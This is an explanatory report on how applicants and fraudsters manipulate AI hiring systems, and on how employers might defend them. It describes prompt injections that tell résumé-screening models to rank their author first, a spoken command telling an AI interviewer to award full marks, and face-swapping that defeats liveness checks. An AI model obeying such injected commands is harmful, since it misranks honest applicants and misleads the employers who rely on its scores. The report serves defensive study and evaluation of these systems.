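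Both commercial models resisted nearly every attack aimed at misusing their tools, but they often followed the injected instructions in SEP, which tests whether a model can keep instructions and data apart. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that commercial models do poorly against injections in ordinary text tasks, but both models did very well on AlpacaFarm, which also consists of text tasks. Their resistance probably depends heavily on what the injected text asks for and how the test counts compliance.

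An employer therefore can't take a low score from a developer's tests of tool use as evidence that a model will screen résumés safely. The attacker in those tests is usually trying to make the model do something the user clearly doesn't want, whereas an applicant who puts an injection in a résumé is seeking a favourable verdict, which the model could properly have given anyway.

How a hiring system passes the résumé to the model may also matter. Chen and colleagues delivered the untrusted text to the commercial models as tool output, which the developers intend their models to trust less. Mu and colleagues put the candidate's profile straight after the job requirements, and 82.6% of direct instructions succeeded on GPT-5. The two studies also used different attacks and probably different amounts of reasoning, so the channel may explain only part of the gap. Employers could easily test its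 effect by sending the same résumés both ways.

### Limiting what a résumé can affect

Designers of a hiring system can also assume that some injections will work and limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule and lists two as suitable for a résumé-screening assistant.

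In a design called map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as a number. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. In a hiring system, each copy would score one résumé and a simple program would sort the scores. A command hidden in a résumé could raise that applicant's score, but it couldn't change how the model reads a rival's résumé or make the system send an email. A system that puts several résumés into one input to compare them doesn't have this protection.

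The other design, called dual LLM, uses two models. One plans the work and can use tools but never receives the untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools. For instance, if the reading model finds an applicant's email address, ordinary software stores it under a label. The planning model can then use the label to have an invitation sent, without receiving anything the applicant wrote.

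Employers could go further and stop the reading model from deciding who meets the requirements. The model might extract only an applicant's four years of Python experience, and a program would compare that with the five years in the job description. A false notice that the job is now entry-level would not affect the program. But fixed questions don't suit unusual careers, which are one reason to use a language model.

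A command could still make the reading model report ten years instead of four. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit in an example where a malicious file can trick the model into treating it as an invoice. They note that an attacker could achieve that anyway by submitting a real invoice. In a hiring system with this design, a hidden command can do little more than a lie in the résumé could.

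### Commands can be blocked, but lies still count as evidence

A screening model can ignore every instruction in a résumé, but it has to let the résumé's claims influence its verdict. Even a model that separates instructions from data perfectly will count an invented job as experience. For this reason, Barach treats visible false claims as a matter for verification and leaves them outside ResumeShield's scope.

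Mu and colleagues found that the two defences together cut the success rate of invented jobs from 41.1% to 7.0%, but the defences might do much worse against invented experience in an actual résumé. The published example of the attack labels the job as hidden, a clue that text from a real PDF would normally lack.

Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contains no command, so training a model to resist commands does little about it. Cleaning the document removes both this text and hidden commands, which makes it the better place for most employers to start.

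### Do human reviewers correct a manipulated score?

The law firm Mintz (2026) tells employers that meaningful human review is the most important safeguard, but this is advice, not a research finding. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more cautious about relying on people to approve software's actions, because tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones.

None of the screening experiments described so far tested whether recruiters notice a manipulated score or follow it. The annotators in the study by Mu and colleagues judged candidates themselves and did not review manipulated verdicts, but most of their unanimous decisions were rejections. Reviewers might therefore catch an attack that promotes someone clearly unsuitable. They would have less reason to overrule a manipulated score that lifts a borderline candidate, because they often disagree about such candidates.

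A direct test would give recruiters the same résumés with unmanipulated scores, manipulated scores or no scores, and compare their decisions. It would also need to cover applicants below the cut-off, whom recruiters never see if they read only the top of the list.

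## What happens when many applicants manipulate the same ranking?

A ranking has a fixed number of places, so an applicant can rise only if somebody else falls. Most experiments on résumé manipulation alter one résumé at a time. Baxi and colleagues also altered several résumés in the same pool, and found that the benefit shrinks towards zero as more résumés are altered.

### Ten résumés for one job

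Baxi and colleagues wrote ten artificial résumés for an IT support job and had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank them. They then added one sentence to a résumé and compared its rank before and after. A "descriptive" sentence praised the candidate in general terms, and an "instructive" one told the model to put the candidate above everyone else. Neither sentence added a qualification. The models received plain text, so the results apply to a visible sentence as well as to a hidden one that remains after text extraction.

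In the equal pool, every candidate had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the mixed pool, five candidates had five years and five had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained when only one résumé contained the sentence. The percentages are success rates, or how often that résumé moved up at all.

| Model and sentence | Equal pool | Mixed pool, ten years' experience | Mixed pool, five years' experience |
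|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, descriptive | 4.2 (86%) | 1.5 (59%) | 3.0 (41%) |
| DeepSeek, instructive | 4.1 (85%) | 2.0 (79%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, descriptive | 0.6 (7%) | 0.1 (14%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructive | 2.4 (60%) | 1.0 (49%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Two figures for GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the equal pool look wrong together. If praise moved a résumé up in only 7.4% of rankings, an average gain of 0.638 places means that those résumés rose by at least 8.6 places on average. The largest possible rise is nine places, from last to first.

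Each applicant's starting place limits the other gains. An applicant who starts in place r can gain at most r − 1 places, which averages 4.5 over the ten places. DeepSeek's gains of 4.1 and 4.2 in the equal pool therefore mean the altered résumé usually came first or close to it. In the mixed pool, if the five more experienced candidates start in the top half, they can gain at most 2 places on average and the other five at most 7. The instructive sentence produced gains close to both limits on DeepSeek.

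Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the attack on average. The maximum possible gain, averaged over all ten candidates, is 4.5 places in either pool, so averaging the gains of the two groups in the mixed pool allows a fair comparison with the equal pool. From the equal pool to the mixed pool, the gain falls from 4.2 to 2.2 places for praise on DeepSeek and from 2.4 to 1.8 for commands on GPT-4o-mini. The conclusion doesn't hold for commands on DeepSeek, the most effective attack in the study, where the gain doesn't fall (4.1 and 4.2).

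The paper also states that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. On DeepSeek, the command lifted a candidate with five years of experience to an average rank between first and second, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

### When most of the pool joins in

The places in a pool of ten always add up to 55, so the gains and losses cancel out. Suppose k of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model ranks all of them above the rest. Each of the k candidates gains (10 − k)/2 places on average, and each of the others loses k/2.

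| Candidates who add the sentence | Average gain for each | Average loss for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

The experiment showed the same decline. On DeepSeek, gains fell steadily as more résumés contained the sentence, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% did. On GPT-4o-mini, commands followed the same pattern, while praise helped applicants little at any stage. In the mixed pool, gains also shrank as more candidates with the same experience manipulated their résumés.

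In the table's extreme case, an applicant who adds the sentence finishes 4.5 places higher on average than if they had abstained, however many others add it. With nine manipulating competitors, for example, adding it raises the applicant from tenth place to an average of 5.5. Baxi and colleagues describe the advantage as competed away, but they measure it against a ranking in which nobody manipulates, which no single applicant can choose. Every applicant has a reason to add the sentence, and if they all do, their average place is the same as if nobody had.

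Real models may penalize abstainers less. If DeepSeek had ranked every altered résumé above the unaltered ones and otherwise kept its order, about two-thirds of the eight manipulators would still have risen, because each would only need to have started below one of the two abstainers. A success rate near zero suggests that the sentence has little effect on the model when most résumés contain it. Baxi and colleagues don't report what happened to the unaltered résumés, but even a small effect would hurt the abstainers. If the eight manipulators gained a quarter of a place each on average, the two abstainers would lose an average of one full place each.

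The experiment covers one job, one measure of quality and two models that have since been surpassed, so the numbers won't carry over exactly. The share of current applicants who manipulate their résumés is also far below 80%. At the rate of about 1% that Zhang and colleagues found, a pool of 250 would contain two or three résumés with hidden text. Baxi and colleagues found that manipulation benefits applicants most at that level. AI-assisted writing is much closer to universal. Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026) cites a figure from the hiring platform Greenhouse that 65% of candidates use AI at some point in an application.

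### Setting a rule that expects manipulation

An employer that expects manipulation can allow for it in advance. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game in two moves. In hiring terms, the employer first publishes a rule f, which returns 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for an applicant with features x. The applicant may then change those features to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the version that gives the best result after costs:

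Δ(x) = argmax_y [ f(y) − c(x, y) ]

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, the difference between −1 and 1, so the applicant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The employer chooses f to maximise

Pr[ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) ]

where h(x) is the correct decision for the applicant's original features. Changing the features never makes anyone better at the job in this model.

Suppose honest scores run from 1 to 100 and the correct decision is to accept anyone with an honest score of at least 50, a cut-off that *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also uses as an example. If each extra point costs 0.1, an applicant will add up to 19 points to be accepted. An employer with a cut-off of 50 will then let in everyone with an honest score of 31 or more. Raising the cut-off to 69 makes every decision correct, because only applicants with honest scores of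 at least 50 will reach it.

That accuracy burdens applicants with honest scores between 50 and 68, who deserve acceptance but now have to inflate their scores to get it. The employer will reject an applicant with an honest score of 60 who refuses. The rule also works only if everyone finds it equally hard to inflate a score, as the table shows.

| Applicant's cost per extra point | Lowest honest score that passes a cut-off of 50 | Lowest honest score that passes a cut-off of 69 |
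|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (good tools) | 11 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 50 |
| 0.2 (poor tools) | 41 | 60 |
| Won't manipulate | 50 | 69 |

With the higher cut-off, an unqualified applicant with good tools passes at 30 and a qualified one with poor tools fails at 59. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) similarly finds that, in the general model, the rule that is best for the institution places a high burden on the individuals it judges and can make the outcome less fair.

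Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as in this example. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable. Their experiment used spam reviews on a Brazilian social network, not job applications. In that experiment, a rule that anticipated manipulation beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong and there was little manipulation.

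An employer may struggle to use this approach on résumés because applicants can reword them with a language model almost effortlessly. If rewording takes no effort, every applicant can reach any score that wording alone can produce, and no cut-off will separate them. Inventing a degree or a job is still risky if somebody checks.

### Giving everyone the same rewrite

Cohen and colleagues adapted the model to applicants who can all rewrite their résumés for free but have tools of unequal quality. In their remedy, described earlier, the employer also rewrites every résumé and counts the higher score. They assume that a rewrite replaces a résumé's style but leaves its facts unchanged, that applicants know which of their own versions will score higher, and that applicants with good tools and those with poor tools are equally qualified.

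The benefit comes from a short calculation. Take an applicant whose original résumé would fail. If their own tool produces a passing version with probability a, and the employer's tool does so with probability e, the chance of acceptance is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − e)

Suppose a is 60% for people with a premium model and 20% for people with a cheap one, a gap of 40 percentage points. If e is 50%, the extra rewrite raises their chances to 80% and 60%, which halves the gap to 20 points. For any e, it multiplies the gap by 1 − e.

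This guarantee holds only if the employer can keep the same cut-off. If the employer's model is very strong, it might raise unqualified applicants' scores beyond what they could otherwise reach, forcing the employer to raise the cut-off. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use. They also prove that if the employer repeats the process many times, the outcome eventually stops depending on which tool the applicant had. That proof requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the applicants' best, so the standard conditions for both proofs are met only if the two models are equally good.

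Repeated rewriting could also let unqualified applicants through. The theory assumes a cut-off that they never pass. If an unqualified applicant had a 10% chance of passing with each rewrite, ten rewrites would get them through about 65% of the time.

In the main experiment, Cohen and colleagues used 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. They randomly gave half the applicants GPT-4o and the rest a weaker tool or none, then scored the results with Resume Matcher. The table shows the share of qualified applicants accepted and the gap between the two groups, before and after the employer added its own GPT-4o rewrite.

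| Weaker group's tool | Job | Qualified people accepted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| None | Designer | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Project manager | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Designer | 33% → 36% | 0 → −1 |

The remedy helped most when one group had no tool. When that group had GPT-4o mini, which was free at the time, the gap between the groups was already small. Even in the best case, the system rejected 62% of qualified applicants, because the researchers set the cut-off to keep unqualified ones out. Resume Matcher scores by word similarity, so an employer whose software uses a language model would have to repeat the test.

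### What employers lose when good writing is free

Tailoring an application used to take effort, so employers could learn something about applicants from whether they had done it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies how language models changed this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The platform's ranking does not use the proposal text, and employers read the proposals and choose whom to hire. The results therefore concern the value of written applications to human readers, not the security of a hiring system.

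A language model graded each proposal on nine questions, giving extra weight to whether the writer had responded to that particular job post. Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15. People who spent longer on a proposal had also tailored it more closely, and the time they spent predicted that they would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less closely tailored.

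To estimate the effect on hiring by merit, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and removed the written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired people in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and people in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for hiring less able people. They would therefore have little financial reason to fix the problem.

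These figures probably overstate what had happened by 2024. The simulation assumes that proposals no longer carry any information, but in the data they still had more than half of their earlier effect on employers' choices. Part of the simulated loss also comes from able freelancers charging more and doing worse when competition is mainly about price, which matters less for a job with a fixed salary.

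### Too many applications to read

When applications take less effort to write, applying to many jobs also takes less effort. Greenhouse counted an average of 116 applications per opening in 2022 and 244 in 2025 across more than 6,000 companies, according to Black Enterprise. Ya Libnan's *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn’t* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, cites the recruiting firm Ashby's figures of roughly 100 applications per hire in early 2021 and 291 now. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) reports that LinkedIn received 11,000 applications a minute in mid-2025, up more than 45% in a year.

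AI explains only part of the near-tripling in applications per hire. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) compares the present with the years before the pandemic. The near-tripling is measured from a different starting date, but 30% more applications per person is far too small an increase to account for it, so a good part of the rise probably comes from more people competing for each job.

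Software that applies to jobs automatically could quickly make matters worse. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*, quotes Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, on tools that cost about $20 and offer to apply to every job on his platform. Greenhouse has about 175,000 live jobs with an average of 254 applicants each. If another 254 people applied to every job, the total number of applications would double.

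A flood of applications can delay screening enough to cause what NIST calls an availability breakdown, even though nobody intends it. The Los Angeles Times' *Trapped in an AI loop* (2026) describes a recent graduate, Mahathi Vinapamula, who estimates that she applied to about 500 jobs over roughly a year. Each employer would have received very few of those applications, so a company's limit on applications per person would hardly affect her. None of these reports describes a rival or a criminal flooding an employer on purpose.

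The increase in applications reduces an honest applicant's chance of being read. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the number employers considered rose only from about 12 to 17, so the share considered fell from roughly 41% to 27%. Applicants who hear nothing then apply to more jobs, which lowers the share again. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports research by the HR software company Employment Hero in which 44% of New Zealand's workforce said an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search. The company partly blames the number of applications.

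Some remedies again limit how many jobs a person can seriously pursue. Greenhouse now lets each person mark one job a month as their top choice, and Chait says that these applicants get hired about five times as often as others. That doesn't show that the mark itself helps, since people probably use it for jobs that suit them. Greenhouse has also bought a voice-interviewing company so that every applicant can have an interview, which takes time that a mass applicant can't spare.

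Recruiters in London told Bloomberg that other employers have gone back to live tests and personal recommendations (*Picture-perfect AI resumes push firms back to tests, referrals*, The Business Times). A live test measures abilities that applicants can't fake with a polished résumé. Recommendations also reduce the number of applications, but they favour people who already know somebody at the company, and applicants without contacts may find that harder to overcome than a badly worded résumé.

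### Is manipulation a form of self-defence?

Many applicants see little wrong in manipulating hiring software because they feel that employers started it by using systems that applicants can't inspect and that may rank them low without explanation. Avery Swartz, who teaches businesses about AI and hires for her own company, says in Now Toronto's *Can gaming AI hiring systems help you land a job?* (2026) that she wouldn't blame people who use such tricks in a desperate market, though she recommends networking instead. In a Greenhouse survey covered by Fortune (2025), 87% of US job seekers said it was important for employers to be transparent. Among recruiters in Ya Libnan's report, only 21% were very confident that their systems weren't screening out qualified people.

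Applicants may overestimate how often software rejects them outright. Black Enterprise cites a study in which 92% of 25 US recruiters said their systems didn't automatically reject résumés for content, formatting or design. The sample is very small, though, and a low ranking has much the same effect as a rejection if the recruiter never reads that far down.

Manipulating the ranking harms the applicants who drop down the list rather than the employer, so it is hard to call it self-defence. Those applicants face the same opaque software, and some may have refused to cheat, while others may never have heard of the trick. Baxi and colleagues add that people who already face barriers to employment may have less access to coaching or AI tools.

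The argument is more convincing when an employer has already raised its cut-off to allow for manipulation. In the numerical example, the qualified applicant with an honest score of 60 has to reach 69 just to get the correct decision. Rewriting a true résumé to be clearer and closer to the job description is a reasonable way to make up the difference. A hidden command to rank its author first is much harder to excuse, because it would also put an applicant with an honest score of 20 first.

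Appeals to honesty are unlikely to stop manipulation while applicants who abstain can lose interviews as a result. Employers can reduce this disadvantage by removing hidden text from every résumé and offering every applicant the same rewrite. They can measure it by testing their software with several manipulated résumés in the same pool, as Baxi and colleagues recommend, and recording what happens to the unaltered ones.

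## Can automated interviews and identity checks be deceived?

Employers may turn to interviews because anyone can now polish a résumé, but candidates can deceive interview software too. If the software scores only words, a candidate can get credit for a language model's answers by reading them aloud. If it also scores the picture, a bookshelf in the background may raise the candidate's score.

### From speech to score

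In a recorded interview, the candidate answers set questions on camera with no interviewer present. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports that HireVue, a large vendor, had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, describes how it scores them in *The latest leap in Hirevue’s assessment technology*. A transcription service turns the speech into text, and a language model trained further on job interviews turns the text into an embedding. The software then uses the embedding to score competencies such as adaptability.

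HireVue built the model for each competency from several thousand answers to a relevant question, which trained analysts had rated. The score therefore predicts how such an analyst would rate the answer, so a convincing lie can score as well as the truth.

The algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA (2021) examined one use of HireVue's scores, in which the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. A candidate who cheats well enough to reach the top group therefore skips the human reviewer.

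Other systems also score the voice and the picture. *AVI-Personality* (2026) lists facial expressions, head movements, speech rate and pitch among the features that early systems used. Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) still combine words, voice and visual behaviour in *E-AVI*. Research systems like these often learn from few people. The dataset in *Listening to the Unspoken* (2025) has 644 people, 450 of them for training, who each answered six questions. With so few examples, a model could learn to give higher scores for something irrelevant, such as better lighting, because the highly rated candidates happened to have it.

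A live AI interview adds follow-up questions. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice platform that writes questions from the job description and the candidate's CV, asks them through an animated interviewer, and chooses follow-ups based on the answers. It then assesses content, voice and non-verbal behaviour. An employer's system with the same design would let candidates steer the conversation towards subjects they had prepared, because they write the CV.

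Candidates also control their surroundings and equipment, but not the scoring standard.

### Glasses, bookshelves and file formats

Several tests from 2020 and 2021 found that interview and personality software responded to factors unrelated to the job. The products have probably changed since, so the results are more useful as a guide to what employers should test than as a description of current software.

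Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how journalists at the German public broadcaster tested a Munich start-up's video software in 2021 with several hundred clips they had made. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. In others, video producers altered recordings of a varied group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor, so any consistent difference in the software's personality profile had to come from that factor.

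Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* names the start-up as Retorio and reports that its software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. The software rated another person much more conscientious with a bookshelf or art in the background. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her score for agreeableness and raised her score for neuroticism. Changes to the sound had little effect, even though the software was supposed to analyse the voice too.

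Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That may be true, but employers buy this kind of software partly to avoid a recruiter's personal taste. The company's co-founder, Christoph Hohenberger, later said that people used Retorio alongside their own judgement and that it was "not an automatic filter".

His comment appears in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, which tested two other products. A journalist took a telephone interview with Curious Thing's software in English and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then answered every question by reading a Wikipedia article aloud in German, and scored 6. She repeated the test and got the same result. MyInterview's software rated her German reading a 73% match for an office job, in the top half of the test applicants, although its transcript was a string of unrelated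 English words.

MyInterview and Curious Thing both returned confident-looking scores for a test interview in German, when an error message would have been more useful. A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had inferred personality traits from the tester's voice. Curious Thing's co-founder called the test a valuable data point because nobody had tried the system in German before.

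*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined software that predicts personality from résumés and online profiles rather than interviews. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers ran documents from 94 technical graduate students through two products, Crystal and Humantic AI. They then changed one detail at a time and checked whether the candidates stayed in the same order on each trait. They measured this with rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. They took 0.90 as the minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

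| Comparison | Product | Rank correlations across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé in two file formats | Humantic AI | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Same résumé in two file formats | Crystal | 0.822 to 0.918 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn address | Humantic AI | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| PDF résumé and LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.233 to 0.526 |

Switching from plain text to PDF roughly doubled two people's Crystal scores for "steadiness" and roughly halved those of two others. The LinkedIn comparison is less reliable because its two runs were about four months apart. But the delay probably explains little of the difference, since the correlations were at least 0.962 when Rhea and colleagues ran identical résumés through Humantic AI 31 days apart.

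The LinkedIn result also exposed a security problem. Once Humantic AI received a document containing an email address and a LinkedIn address, it linked the two and returned the same profile whenever that email address appeared again. The researchers could then change a LinkedIn profile's score by submitting a linked résumé that contained words such as "sneaky". A rival might have been able to lower someone else's score this way without altering that person's file.

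Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined in order to stay neutral. The two subscriptions cost about $3,000 in total, so many employers could afford a similar test before buying.

HireVue made the clearest change. EPIC (2021), a US privacy organisation, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's use of facial recognition and opaque algorithms. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it would stop relying on facial analysis, and Zuloaga writes that new models had already stopped using video in early 2020. In September 2021 the company also began removing tone of voice and pauses, because its research had found they added little to the predictions. Glasses and bookshelves can't directly affect a model that scores only the transcript.

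### Answers from a language model

Scoring only the words removes many irrelevant influences, but words are the part of an interview that a language model can most easily supply. A candidate can run a chatbot beside the interview window, let it listen to the question, and read its answer aloud, and the transcript won't show who composed it.

*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collected accounts of recorded AI interviews from candidates and Reddit users. Forty-one Reddit users and nine interviewed candidates described deliberately using certain keywords. Twenty-six Reddit users described outside help, including language models that wrote polished answers and voice bots that delivered them. Some blamed the format, which gave them no facial reactions to respond to and limited how often they could re-record. These self-reports suggest that some people use such help, but people who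 post about AI interviews aren't a representative sample, so the counts don't measure how common it is.

Measuring how well employers detect it is even harder. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) faced the same problem in online surveys. The researchers randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use a language model or not, to learn what its use looks like. But some behaviour common among real online participants, such as browsing other websites during the survey, didn't appear in this supervised setting. In the main study, nobody knew for certain which answers came from a model, so the researchers describe their warning signs as "not definitive".

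Interview software that flags long pauses or eyes moving across a screen would face the same difficulty. Honest candidates also pause when they are nervous or answering in a second language, and many look at notes. A vendor can't tell how many flags are correct without interviews in which someone knows who cheated.

Follow-up questions help only if the candidate has to answer them without the software that produced the first answer. A candidate who rehearsed on a practice platform and one who reads from a hidden window may produce equally good transcripts, but the difference appears when an interviewer asks them in person to explain the same project.

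### Instructions spoken to the interviewer

A candidate can also try prompt injection aloud, by telling the AI interviewer to award full marks. After transcription, the command reaches the scoring model as text, much like a command hidden in a résumé. The attack might work on a general language model that reads the transcript and writes an assessment. It should be less effective against a model trained only to predict a human rating, like the HireVue models that Zuloaga describes, because such a model hasn't learned to follow commands.

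*CoMAI* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI interviewer designed to resist prompt injection. A separate security model checks each answer before the scoring model receives it, using fixed rules and an assessment of the answer's meaning. If the security model detects an attack, it can issue a warning, give the minimum score or end the interview. The researchers applied the system to university admissions and claim full protection against prompt injection.

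An employer should treat that claim with caution until somebody has tested the system in spoken job interviews against attackers who know about the filter. The false-alarm rate matters just as much when one alarm can end an interview. A candidate for a security job who explains how prompt injection works would probably have to use some of the phrases the filter flags.

Spoken commands are harder to hide than white text, because anyone who plays the recording will hear them. But in the arrangement ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went straight to the next stage, possibly without anyone playing their recordings.

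### Synthetic faces and voices

Face-swapping software can replace a candidate's face during a live call. It alters each webcam frame and sends the result to the interview program through a virtual camera, which the program treats as an ordinary one. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that this can be done with a consumer graphics card and a single public photograph of the face to be swapped in.

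People are unreliable at spotting fake images and videos. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of still images and reports that untrained people often did little better than guessing. Videos seem easier to judge. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 282 of 390 deepfake videos (72%) and 308 of 390 real ones (79%). They were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so an interviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a candidate is real. An interviewer concentrating on a candidate's answers will probably notice less than these participants, who knew they were looking for fakes.

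Software can detect swapped faces better if it makes the candidate move. Firc and colleagues tested a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a live person is on camera. It asks for a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering one eye, while a detector looks for flaws in the image. Six volunteers completed 36 genuine sessions and 72 with faces swapped by two publicly available tools. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

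Movement made attacks easier to detect. The chance that the detector rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session was 87.8% while people held still and 98.8% while they performed the actions.

The familiar test of covering part of the face with a hand made one tool's output harder to detect than holding still did, lowering the same measure from 91.0% to 84.0%. This may be because the tool has a setting that leaves objects in front of the face untouched, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the setting off. Employers therefore can't choose a gesture once and keep relying on it.

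The attacks also took longer to pass the system's checks, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds per action, depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Timing was much less effective than the image detector at identifying attacks, and a rule based on it could also penalise people with slow computers or stiff necks.

The next table applies the error rates to 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 use a synthetic face. This 1% share is illustrative, not an estimate of how common the practice is.

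| Who or what checks | Fakes caught, out of 100 | Honest candidates wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| People judging recorded videos | 72 | about 2,080 |
| The liveness check | 97 | 1,100 |

Even with the liveness check, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be honest. The two studies used different videos, so the table can't show exactly how much better the software is.

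A cloned voice doesn't improve a score based only on the transcript, but it can hide who is speaking or let a bot answer without the candidate. The Reddit accounts suggest that some people have tried this, but they don't show how often it succeeded or whether anyone noticed.

### Workers hired under false identities

The best-documented deception of employers by remote candidates relies mainly on stolen identities. In cases US prosecutors have brought, North Korean IT workers applied for jobs as Americans, and helpers in the United States made the workers appear to be based there.

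After a worker gets a job under a stolen name, the employer sends a laptop to a "laptop farm", an address in the United States where an accomplice receives the machines and lets the workers control them from abroad (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). In April 2026 the Justice Department announced sentences of 108 and 92 months for Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who ran such farms. Their scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

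Oleksandr Didenko was sentenced to 60 months for stealing Americans' identities and selling them to workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies (US Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*). A woman named Chapman kept laptops in her home, installed remote-access software and filled out identity forms for the workers (Fortune, 2025). CyberScoop reports that another group obtained work at 64 companies and nearly $950,000 in pay.

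Besides collecting wages, some of these workers stole confidential data from their employers and extorted them, according to the US Department of Justice, which cites FBI announcements. The department says the schemes usually involve stolen identities, alias emails, accounts on social media, payment and job sites, false websites, proxy computers and third parties. It doesn't mention synthetic faces or voices. Some workers may have used them in interviews, but the convictions are evidence of identity fraud, and the method prosecutors describe can work without a deepfake.

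Neither court cases nor estimates from companies that sell identity checks can establish what share of candidates are fake. Court cases include only schemes that somebody discovered, and high estimates help the companies sell their products.

### What the checks cost honest candidates

A liveness check can show only that a live person is on camera, so a North Korean worker who shows his own face while using an American's name can pass it. To catch him, the employer has to compare his face with an identity document or a trusted photograph. The system that Firc and colleagues tested tracked whether the face stayed the same during a session, but that doesn't establish whose face it is.

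Looking up a name and address may not expose a stolen identity, because the details belong to a real person and may all be correct. The check is much stronger when someone compares the photograph on the identity document with the candidate, preferably in person, where face-swapping software can't be used.

The 11.1% false-rejection rate in the liveness test is also very uncertain. It comes from only 36 genuine sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the same six people supplied all the sessions. Firc and colleagues excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. The system requires candidates to complete every action in time, so an honest person who was too slow would fail in practice but wouldn't be counted in the published rate.

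All six volunteers came from the same broad ethnic group, so the test can't show whether the system rejects some groups more often than others. The actions are also likely to be harder for people with limited movement, a facial difference or poor eyesight. An employer that uses such a check needs to offer these candidates an alternative that doesn't count against them.

Technical safeguards in interview scoring can create a similar burden. HireVue returns an error instead of a score when the recording of any assessed question is too poor. This is safer than scoring a bad recording, but it means one failed answer leaves the whole interview unscored. If each of six answers independently had a 2% chance of failing, about 11% of candidates would get an error. Employers should offer them another attempt, since the only problem may be a faulty microphone.

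In-person interviews make it much harder for candidates to get hidden help with their answers, and they rule out virtual cameras. But candidates have to travel and take time off work, which is hardest for carers, disabled people and those who live far away. Employers can reduce this burden by checking identity late in the hiring process. If only the person about to be hired has to show an identity document and collect the laptop in person, laptop farms don't receive the deliveries they depend on, and the other applicants don't have to travel.

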